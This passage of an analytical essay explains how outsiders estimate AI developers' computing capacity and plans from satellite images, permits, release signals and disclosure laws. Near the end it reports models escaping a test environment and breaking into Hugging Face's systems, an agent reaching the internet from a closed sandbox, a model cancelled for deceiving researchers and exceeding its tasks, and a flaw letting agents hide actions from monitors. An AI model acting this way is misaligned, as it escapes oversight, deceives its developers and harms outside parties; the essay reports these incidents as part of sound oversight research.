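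| Hiring | The developer advertises for data-centre staff and training engineers | A few months to a year | People have left, or the whole company is growing |

The land figure is based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1,000 MW of power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The cooling and chip figures come from Epoch's work on particular sites. The other figures are rough judgements. Companies don't always take the steps in this order. In Memphis, for example, xAI ran gas turbines for about a year before it received a permit.

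Building a data centre costs far more than announcing one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost at about $38 billion for each gigawatt (1,000 MW) of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networks. Hardly any company would spend that for show, so the spending is good evidence that a company expects to need a lot of computing. It is much weaker evidence of a large training run, because companies also need data centres to run finished models for their users.

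A large chip order can look like preparation for an enormous training run when the developer may plan to use the chips for something else. According to TechNode (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plan said that DeepSeek meant to use the chips to answer users' requests and had no current plans to train models on them.

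Government policy can also explain construction. China's latest energy plan calls for connecting data centres to green energy, and Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) suggests that Beijing wants them to use up surplus renewable power. A new data centre beside a wind farm may therefore reflect energy policy as much as any developer's plans.

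Most of the steps on the list have to happen only once per site. When a site is working, its owner can start another training run there without clearing land or ordering more chips. The final steps, such as loading the data and starting the program, happen inside the building. Outsiders can therefore use the list to get early warning of new capacity, but not to predict a particular run or what the developer will do with the capacity.

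### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's estimates start with finding the site. Its researchers use news reports, company announcements, permits and social media to narrow the search, then look through satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it by their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

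A data centre can look like a warehouse from above. Epoch AI tells the two apart by the combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size is more likely to have lorries and loading bays along its sides.

The researchers then identify, count and measure the cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the amount of heat a site can remove limits how much computing equipment it can run. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the researchers recognised the units, long boxes with 24 fans on top of each, as air-cooled chillers. Counting the fans requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products estimates each unit's cooling capacity from its type, its floor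 area and the number and diameter of its fans.

The next step is to convert cooling into IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get from power to chips, the researchers use a second formula:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of each chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

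Outsiders usually have to infer which chips a site contains from what its owner has bought, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. For instance, a Google site that opened in early 2026 would probably contain a mix of Google's own TPU v6e and TPU v7 chips.

Finally, they express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. One H100-equivalent is 1.979×10¹⁵ operations (additions or multiplications) a second on 8-bit numbers. Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and its chips use 1,000 watts each, or 1,740 watts including their share of the other equipment. The site can run about 57,000 chips. If each is twice as fast as an H100, the site has about 115,000 H100-equivalents. This unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, but memory and software also affect how useful a chip is, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute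 Does China Have?* points out.

Permits provide a check on these calculations. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists how many there are and how much power each produces. Companies often install enough backup power for the whole site, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less, so Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence. Its six estimates of total power for Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

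### How wrong the estimates may be

The true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions such as fan speed. The Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts cannot determine fan speed from satellite images. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time.

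In the two cases where Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. In other cases it had only a reference value, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, and the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. The researchers had adjusted the model to fit the reference data, so this second result is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. A better test would use sites left out of the adjustment.

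Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1,500 MW. They noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind might have looked plausible. The model also does not work for Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

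### Google's data centre in Omaha

Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how these errors affect an estimate of what a data centre could train. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, lists three working buildings with a total of 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. Their chips have a combined peak speed of 3.93×10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second.

Chips never run at their peak speed throughout a training run. Assume that they average 40 per cent of it and that Google devotes the whole site to one run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

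3.93×10²⁰ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.2×10²⁷ operations

Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because it believes most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, the chips would work at about half the speed and perform about 6×10²⁶ operations. The largest known run in Epoch's summary of its findings, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ operations. Omaha could probably have done a run of that size in three months with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

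The table carries the errors through. All its figures are in units of 10²⁶ operations.

| Assumption about the site | 8-bit run | 16-bit run |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's figures are exactly right | 12 | 6 |
| Power is wrong by up to a factor of 1.4 | 9 to 17 | 4 to 9 |
| Power is wrong by up to a factor of 2 | 6 to 24 | 3 to 12 |
| Power is right, but Building 3 is not working yet | 5 | 3 |

More than half of Omaha's estimated computing is in Building 3 (the last row), and nobody outside Google has confirmed that the building is running. Epoch AI estimated that it would be working by 30 June because it looked almost complete in mid-May 2026.

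The type of chip could matter even more than the error in power. Epoch puts each building in Omaha at 79 MW, but it puts Building 1, which opened in 2024, at 40,000 H100-equivalents and Building 3 at 111,000. An analyst who knew a building's power exactly but assumed the wrong generation of chips could therefore misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of almost three.

Omaha is also one of the places where Epoch checked its cooling model against a permit. It counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit gave the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW. The close match confirms only the cooling capacity. The cooling overhead at a Google site should be no more than about 1.2, so the published formula would give the building at least 175 MW of IT power, more than twice the 79 MW in the Omaha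 entry. Epoch must have used other evidence for the 79 MW figure, or assumed that many of the towers were spare.

The entry's $9 billion cost estimate adds no evidence about the site's size, because Epoch calculates it from the same power figure. The power, chip and cost estimates all depend on the cooling towers, so an analyst who treated them as three separate signs of a large site would be counting the same evidence three times.

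### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

Chips also made a large difference at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has built an AI data centre with its own Ascend chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* put the site at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this at 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the Memphis site that then had the most.

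Horinger is much closer to Colossus 2 in power than in computing capacity. It has about 18 per cent of Colossus 2's IT power, but only about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. An analyst who measured Horinger's power correctly but assumed that it had the same chips as Colossus 2 would have estimated its capacity at about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch's estimate.

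According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers found four buildings with dense cooling, three of them already working, and calculated a total capacity of 286 MW. They compared this with the power available from the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The figures agree reasonably well, but engineers would have sized the buildings, substation and generators for the same planned load, so the agreement is better evidence of what Huawei designed the site to run than of what it was running.

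Epoch AI looked for spinning fans to judge which buildings were working. A satellite may record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan leaves coloured traces in the picture. In March 2026, the researchers saw water vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May they saw fan motion and parked cars at Building 4, and concluded that it had started operating.

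These signs cannot show how many of the racks inside hold chips, so Epoch reduced its estimates based on a report that about 76 per cent of racks in the surrounding development district, the Horinger New Area, were occupied. Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier than that average. If they were full, the same method would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

According to a local government announcement, another building, Building 2, had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September 2026. Epoch allowed three more months for installing the servers and estimated that the building would start operating in late December. A separate report that the campus might grow to as many as 50 buildings remained unconfirmed, and Epoch did not include that expansion in its forecast.

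### The gas turbines in Memphis

Outsiders can learn things from a site's power supply that its owner has not disclosed. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first Colossus data centre in South Memphis in June 2024. In May 2025, the city's utility announced that the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid and that xAI had asked for another 150 MW. Those figures left out a second source of electricity at the site.

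In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal organisation that opposed pollution from xAI's Memphis site, arranged for a small aircraft to photograph the site. The pictures showed 35 gas turbines, which the center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* describes as more than double the number previously disclosed. The city's mayor, Paul Young, responded that xAI had told him it was operating only 15 of the turbines.

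His claim was compatible with the photographs, since a company may keep spare turbines. In late April the organisation flew over again with a thermal camera and found more than 30 turbines giving off heat. Willison (2025) cites the Guardian's count of 33. That many would hardly have been hot if xAI had been running only 15. The second flight showed that xAI was using nearly all the turbines photographed on the first.

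The images could not show whether the turbines were legal. The Federation of American Scientists states that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and calls the extra ones a clear violation. The Southern Environmental Law Center maintains in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) that the company installed all 35 without any permit. The opposing argument was that temporary turbines could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. County officials agreed that xAI didn't need one, but Floodlight reports in *'A different set of rules'* that longstanding federal policy required it.

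On 2 July 2025 the county approved 15 turbines for xAI. A satellite image from the day before showed at least 24 still on the site. By 19 October there were 12, which the Federation of American Scientists takes as evidence that xAI was complying. That number was within the limit, but an image cannot show how long the turbines ran or how much they polluted.

The law centre was campaigning against xAI, so readers had reason to be careful with its conclusions. But anyone could count the turbines in its photographs, and the heat in its thermal images was hard to dismiss. Those images were good evidence that the data centre needed far more electricity than the grid was supplying. They did not show whether its chips were training a model or serving users.

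### What satellite images can and cannot show

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished site. Land clearing, foundations, steel frames, roofs and cooling equipment are visible from above and appear in a fairly regular order. Once a data centre is complete, little changes outside it. Parked cars show that staff are probably there, but not what they are doing.

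Analysts can sometimes tell whether equipment is on, as fan motion at Horinger and hot turbines in Memphis show, but not how hard the chips are working. Epoch AI estimates that data centres use 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average, because of maintenance and idle time. Better thermal images may help analysts judge the workload. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which the federation thinks would probably show useful detail at data centres.

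Ordinary images cannot show the chips, racks or cooling equipment inside a finished building. But before a data hall's roof goes on, the layout of its foundations may show how many rows of racks it will hold. An analyst who starts watching after that needs earlier photographs of the site to see this evidence.

In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they draw. The federation's study accepts that the chips can't be seen but defends broad estimates of capacity. It notes that Epoch's method gave roughly 200 to 500 MW for the first Colossus site, which had an expected capacity of 300 MW. This result supports both sides, since the range includes the expected figure but is very wide. The study's author also helped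 to build Epoch's database, so her defence is not an independent test of its method.

Images have a clearer advantage over a company's own statements. In October 2024 Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. An image taken the day before confirmed that work had started. In April 2025 the company reported that the site's steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and steel was still going up in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", as the study notes, but no ordinary reading of the phrase fits the images.

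The company at first also promised that Ajman would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. It later gave a date of December 2026 for the initial phase, which fitted the images much better. An analyst who believed the first announcement would have expected the capacity more than a year too early. Such announcements are easy to make and help attract customers and investors, so they are weak evidence of progress.

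Satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, according to the study. The buildings can look generic, and smaller data centres may be inside existing offices or factories. An analyst may also mistake a neighbour's substation for part of the site. Even in Madison County, where Epoch succeeded, the researchers first learned where to look from news reports.

Epoch AI's coverage of the world's AI computing has grown quickly. When it launched its database in November 2025, the 13 sites in it held about 2.5 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 per cent. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 30 and 79 per cent.

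This range affects how much an analyst can infer when a suspected data centre is missing from the database. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer has another site, and treats the coverage figure as the chance that Epoch would have listed it. Its absence would lower the probability to about 35 per cent, or to between 17 and 41 per cent given the uncertainty in coverage. A very large American site is more likely to be listed than the coverage figure implies, and a small or foreign one is less likely.

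Chinese sites are especially hard to find in public sources. In September 2026, the database covered 86 sites, only three of them in China. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes the low number to the limits of what outsiders can verify, not to where companies are building. Facilities that a state deliberately hides would be even harder to find.

Analysts can also count the chips a country has obtained, without finding the buildings that house them. ChinaTalk added up the chips that China had bought legally, smuggled, made at home or could use remotely, and estimated its total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on how much computing China's models needed, gave nearly the same number. ChinaTalk still claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten, because nobody outside knows how many chips have been smuggled or how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad. Horinger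 would be about 3 per cent of that total, so even a precise measurement of the site would do little to narrow the national estimate.

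## From an AI developer's capacity to its plans

Analysts often use a developer's computing capacity to forecast what the developer will do. They reason that nobody pays for so many chips except to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and conclude that the developer will train and release one.

Every step in this argument can fail. Suppose an analyst estimates an 80 per cent chance that the developer controls the capacity, a 60 per cent chance that it will use most of that capacity for one very large training run within a year, a 70 per cent chance that the run will produce a model worth releasing, and a 70 per cent chance that the developer will release it on time. If each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of the whole sequence is about 24 per cent. The chance of a new model may still be much higher, because the developer could also make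 one with a smaller run or on chips that nobody has connected with it.

### Who uses the chips

Developers rent much of their capacity. For example, Oracle owns the Abilene data centre that serves OpenAI. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much they use, because companies sometimes keep rental deals secret.

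Epoch AI lists the user of Google's Omaha site as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". DeepMind is Google's own AI laboratory, so this is a reasonable guess, but Google also rents chips to other developers, including Anthropic. Even a precise measurement of Omaha's capacity would not show whose model the site was training.

Forecasts of capacity also depend on guesses about plans. Epoch expects Google's Omaha site to grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents by July 2028. Nearly four-fifths of that would be in two buildings that Google had not started by mid-May 2026. Epoch expects these buildings because Google has cleared enough land for them. It assumes that the first will take 20 months to build, as the previous one did. The cleared land is good evidence that Google wanted room to expand, but much weaker evidence that it will expand by a particular date.

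A training run can use more computing than any one site can supply. OpenAI trained GPT 4.5, which it released in February 2025, on several clusters because no single one had enough capacity, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*. An analyst who assumed that the largest cluster set the upper limit would have underestimated the run.

Analysts can estimate the size of a finished training run from the number of chips used and how long it lasted. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and 90 to 165 days. It based the chip range partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Multiplying the low figures gives 3.6 million chip-days, and the high figures give 16.5 million, more than four times as many. The likely error is smaller, because the two figures are unlikely to both be at the same extreme.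 But even for a finished run, not knowing the dates adds almost as much uncertainty as not knowing the number of chips.

### Training, experiments or customers

Developers use the same chips to train models, run experiments and answer users' requests. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its computing for experiments rather than for serving users or for the training runs that produced its models, according to press reports that Epoch AI analysed. An analyst who assumed that year that all of OpenAI's chips were meant for one enormous training run would have been badly wrong.

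Power measurements could help distinguish training from other work. A large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, which compute together and then pause together while they exchange results or save a copy of the model. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024, these pauses could change the data centre's power use by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Chips that answer users' requests work more independently, and their power use tends to rise and fall with the time of day.

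These patterns suggest a training run, but companies can also keep power use high during quiet hours by running experiments. If a site would stay near full power all night 90 per cent of the time during a training run and 45 per cent of the time otherwise, observing this would give a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise a 50 per cent probability of a training run to 67 per cent. Sudden drops across the whole site would be stronger evidence.

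Newer training methods make it harder to tell training apart from serving users. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. The model must produce many answers in the process, so much of the work resembles responding to users.

Outsiders would also need access to the measurements. A satellite with a thermal camera takes only occasional readings. The electricity company has a meter at the grid connection, but it normally needs the customer's permission or a legal order to share detailed readings. That meter also doesn't measure power from turbines on the site, and batteries like those at xAI's Colossus 2 can smooth out swings in the power drawn from the grid. Only the data centre's owner can let somebody put meters on the racks.

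In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose such sensors as one way for states to check each other's compliance. A developer would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would repeat samples of that work on separate computers that both sides trusted. The sensors would help show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing the site could have done. Companies would first have to manufacture and install the sensors, and researchers still can't reliably predict how much power a given workload should use. The method depends on the developer's cooperation, so it can't help someone watching from outside the site detect an undeclared run.

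### GPT-5 and the smaller run

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a failed forecast from capacity. OpenAI had used about 100 times as much computing for each whole-numbered GPT model as for the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that, on this trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.

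OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less computing than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had plenty of capacity and was getting more.

Epoch attributes this to a change in the best way to use the chips. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training, the training that follows it. New reasoning techniques then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

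That explains why OpenAI could make a better model with less computing, but not why it chose not to apply the new techniques to a larger one. Epoch thinks the company was short of time. Scaling up post-training required experiments and suitable data, and rivals were gaining customers, especially for coding. This is plausible, but Epoch is inferring it from outside the company, and no one could have worked it out from the size of OpenAI's data centres.

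OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more computing in total than developing GPT-4.5. An analyst could have correctly predicted more research from the growing capacity, but would have been wrong to predict a larger final training run.

Epoch also forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more computing to train than GPT-4.5, because developers could not keep expanding post-training so quickly without raising the total. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the company does not normally publish how much computing its models took, so the release alone did not show whether the forecast was right.

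A very large training run may also produce a model that the company does not release. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it, and then withheld it. Epoch notes that Behemoth used more than three times as much computing as GPT-4 but did not clearly outperform the best models from competing laboratories.

### DeepSeek's surprise

The opposite error became apparent on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. American export controls had been meant to keep the best chips out of China, and the release surprised officials in Washington. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

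DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. It reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. The usual approximation for training compute is six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number in the model that it uses for a given piece of text) and each token, the small units into which developers divide text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

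6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ operations

The Chinese model's training run took less than a hundredth of the computing used in the largest known run. The chips would have needed only about 3 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. No satellite analyst could have singled out that building, so the absence of a giant Chinese data centre was poor evidence that no such model was coming.

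DeepSeek's own releases were better evidence. It had released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published V3, with a detailed technical report, in December. Anyone who tested those models had several weeks' notice that DeepSeek was close to the frontier.

The case does not show that capacity is unimportant. DeepSeek's figures for V3 left out earlier research and experiments, which probably used many more chips, and OpenAI had previewed o1 four months before R1 came out. Limited capacity may have slowed DeepSeek, but officials were wrong if they thought it ruled out a competitive model.

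### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A developer that has the chips and a plan may still not go ahead on schedule. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

In September, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, but that OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. For three weeks, an outsider who relied on the company's last statement would have thought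 training was still paused.

The buildings would have given little sign that OpenAI had stopped frontier training, because a company that stops one kind of work can use its chips for another. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI used a vast amount of computing on AI agents that searched its training environments for weaknesses. Even an accurate power meter might therefore have shown busy chips while frontier training was stopped.

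OpenAI was also planning to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled the release after the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done.

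Someone who had seen the release plan in early September would have had direct evidence and still wrongly forecast GPT-6.1 in October, much as Oster accurately reported German attack dates that were then postponed. The delay was short, however, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An analyst who had forecast an improved Astra by the end of the year would have been right.

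These pauses also show how easily a developer can change course before a release. A developer that stops a training run loses time and may fall behind its rivals, but it keeps its chips and can restart from a saved copy of the model, whereas an army that stands down has to move its soldiers and supplies home. Large data centres are therefore strong evidence that a company will keep doing AI work for years, but they don't help much in predicting what it will do next month.

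### Signs of a coming release

Public deployment requires some preparation that outsiders can see, and enthusiasts search for signs of it. Engineers add the model's name to apps and websites, business partners prepare their own announcements, and the developer may test the model on real users under a false name.

In late April 2024, an unknown model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Two entries with similar names followed in early May. On 13 May OpenAI released GPT-4o, and one of its researchers confirmed that one of the two May entries had been a version of it. Many users had correctly guessed that OpenAI was testing a new model, but some thought it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

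Leaked announcements usually give less notice but are more precise. In August 2025, GitHub, a code-hosting service owned by Microsoft, briefly published a post about GPT-5 shortly before OpenAI released the model. A partner has little reason to write such a post unless the developer has shared a release date.

Many people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, according to Epoch AI, but it came out 21 months later. Rumours in the spring of 2023 were that OpenAI would finish training it that December, although the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly in April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. His denial was not conclusive, since a company may want to hide its plans from rivals, but it deserved more weight than an anonymous rumour. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably also an attempt to make a model called GPT-5, so an observer might have correctly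 identified a large training run but been wrong about the product's name.

A model's name in an app's code shows that somebody prepared for it, but engineers also write code for products that never appear. Anonymous entries on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard have a similar weakness, because developers test versions they don't intend to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the leaderboard, reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4.

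Frequent releases also make forecasts look better than they are. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then two more GPT-6 models within weeks. Someone who predicts that such a company will release something in the next month will usually be right without looking at any code. To judge whether the signs are useful, an analyst would need to count all the names and rumours, including those that led to nothing, and compare their accuracy with that of forecasts based only on how often the company releases models.

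### Models that never leave the company

A developer can skip nearly all these steps when it deploys a model internally. Its staff need no price list, launch partner or public test, and they may use the model to write code or run experiments for months before the public hears of it. The chips are in the same buildings and give off the same heat whether they serve staff or customers.

A company may get some of the greatest benefits from a model, and take some of the greatest risks, before releasing it. Outsiders learned something about OpenAI's internal testing from the July break-in only because the models got out and damaged somebody else's systems. OpenAI has since decided to conduct frontier training without internet access. If this works, such accidents will be rarer, but outsiders will also lose one of the few ways they have learned what is happening inside the company.

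A lack of outside reports is therefore very weak evidence against internal deployment. If outsiders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing a deployment, hearing nothing would lower a 50 per cent estimate that it had happened only to about 49 per cent. Even a developer may not have a complete record of what its models do. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors.

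A laboratory's silence in research journals is harder to interpret. Flyorov could infer secret work from the missing fission papers in 1942 because physicists had published so many before. AI companies, however, have withheld important details of their work for years. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, its design or how much computing its training took, citing competition and safety. Because such secrecy is now normal, the lack of a detailed paper on a new model is weak evidence of a breakthrough.

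A sudden change in what a team publishes would be more informative. If a team that had published on one training method every few months stopped, while its colleagues kept publishing on other subjects, the company might have decided that the method was valuable. The team might also have failed, moved to another project or left for a competitor. The gap gives an analyst a reason to look for other evidence, such as whether the same people still work together, but the analyst cannot tell from it what they have achieved.

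### Why developers are easier to ask than armies

An AI developer's specific plans are harder to infer from indirect evidence than an army's. An army about to attack has to move ammunition and medical supplies to places where it would hardly need them in peacetime, but a developer's next training run may look much like its previous one. Data centres are also useful whatever their owner decides, whereas keeping a large, idle force at a border is expensive.

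Direct evidence, however, is more common for AI developers. Governments planning a surprise attack try to keep it secret, but developers want customers, investors and recruits to know about their next product. OpenAI has even announced when it paused its training and why. These statements serve the company's interests, and a company may announce a model too early to discourage people from buying a rival's. But outsiders can check a statement that includes a date, and a company that repeatedly misses its dates will find it harder to persuade people.

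Employees are another source, since they change jobs often and some speak publicly about what they saw. Their accounts can be direct evidence if they took part in a decision, although former employees may have a grievance and may know only one part of the company. Employers can also discourage them from speaking. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they gave other staff a reason to be careful about what they told outsiders.

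### What the law requires

Governments can require developers to disclose things that satellite images would not show. Three particularly relevant laws apply at different points in a model's life cycle.

| Law | In force | What a developer must disclose, and when | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | That a model's training has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations, within two weeks of meeting that threshold or knowing that it will | The European Commission, which publishes a list of such models |
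| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A report on each new frontier model (more than 10²⁶ operations), no later than its deployment | The public |
| | | For large developers, a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| | | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The same office |
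| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | For large developers, registration, a published safety framework, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | A state office; the framework is public |

The EU rule comes closest to giving warning of a training run. Developers normally plan large runs in detail, so they should know in advance that a run will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A 90-day run the size of Grok 4's, about 5×10²⁶ operations, would pass it in less than two days. Even if the notification period started only then, the deadline would fall about 16 days after the run began. The Commission could therefore learn of the model months before its release, though the public might not.

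Training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, took only about a third of the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so a similar model would not trigger the duty automatically. The Act also mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, and its preamble suggests that some models used purely for internal processes fall outside it.

California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly, since its definition of a catastrophic risk assessment includes the danger that a model might evade its developer's control. But the state receives a summary of risks, which need not describe everything the model is doing, and the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Developers can publish the report on a new model on the day they deploy it, so the report need not give advance notice. The law also protects employees who report certain serious dangers to the authorities, but it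 does not give them a general right to tell journalists about the next release.

New York gives developers less time than California does to report an incident, but in both states that period begins only when something has gone wrong. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the public that it has decided to start a training run or to give a new model to its staff.

A state that sues an AI developer can seek internal documents and question employees under oath. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, has also opened an inquiry into the large AI developers. Evidence obtained in these ways may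 be direct, and lying about it is risky, but courts can keep it confidential, and it usually concerns decisions the company made long ago.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside researchers who work inside a company could see its plans before the company acts on them. Until recently, outside researchers had much less access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the model online, received written answers to questions, and needed OpenAI's approval of the text it published.

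In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with access like an employee's. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They would not need to infer a training run from indirect evidence such as cooling towers.

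The companies then had to agree on terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

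Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator while still working out what the evaluators could see and how they would report. Anthropic pays for the work and already had a commercial partnership with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

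OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a limited task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine human control during training, tests and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.
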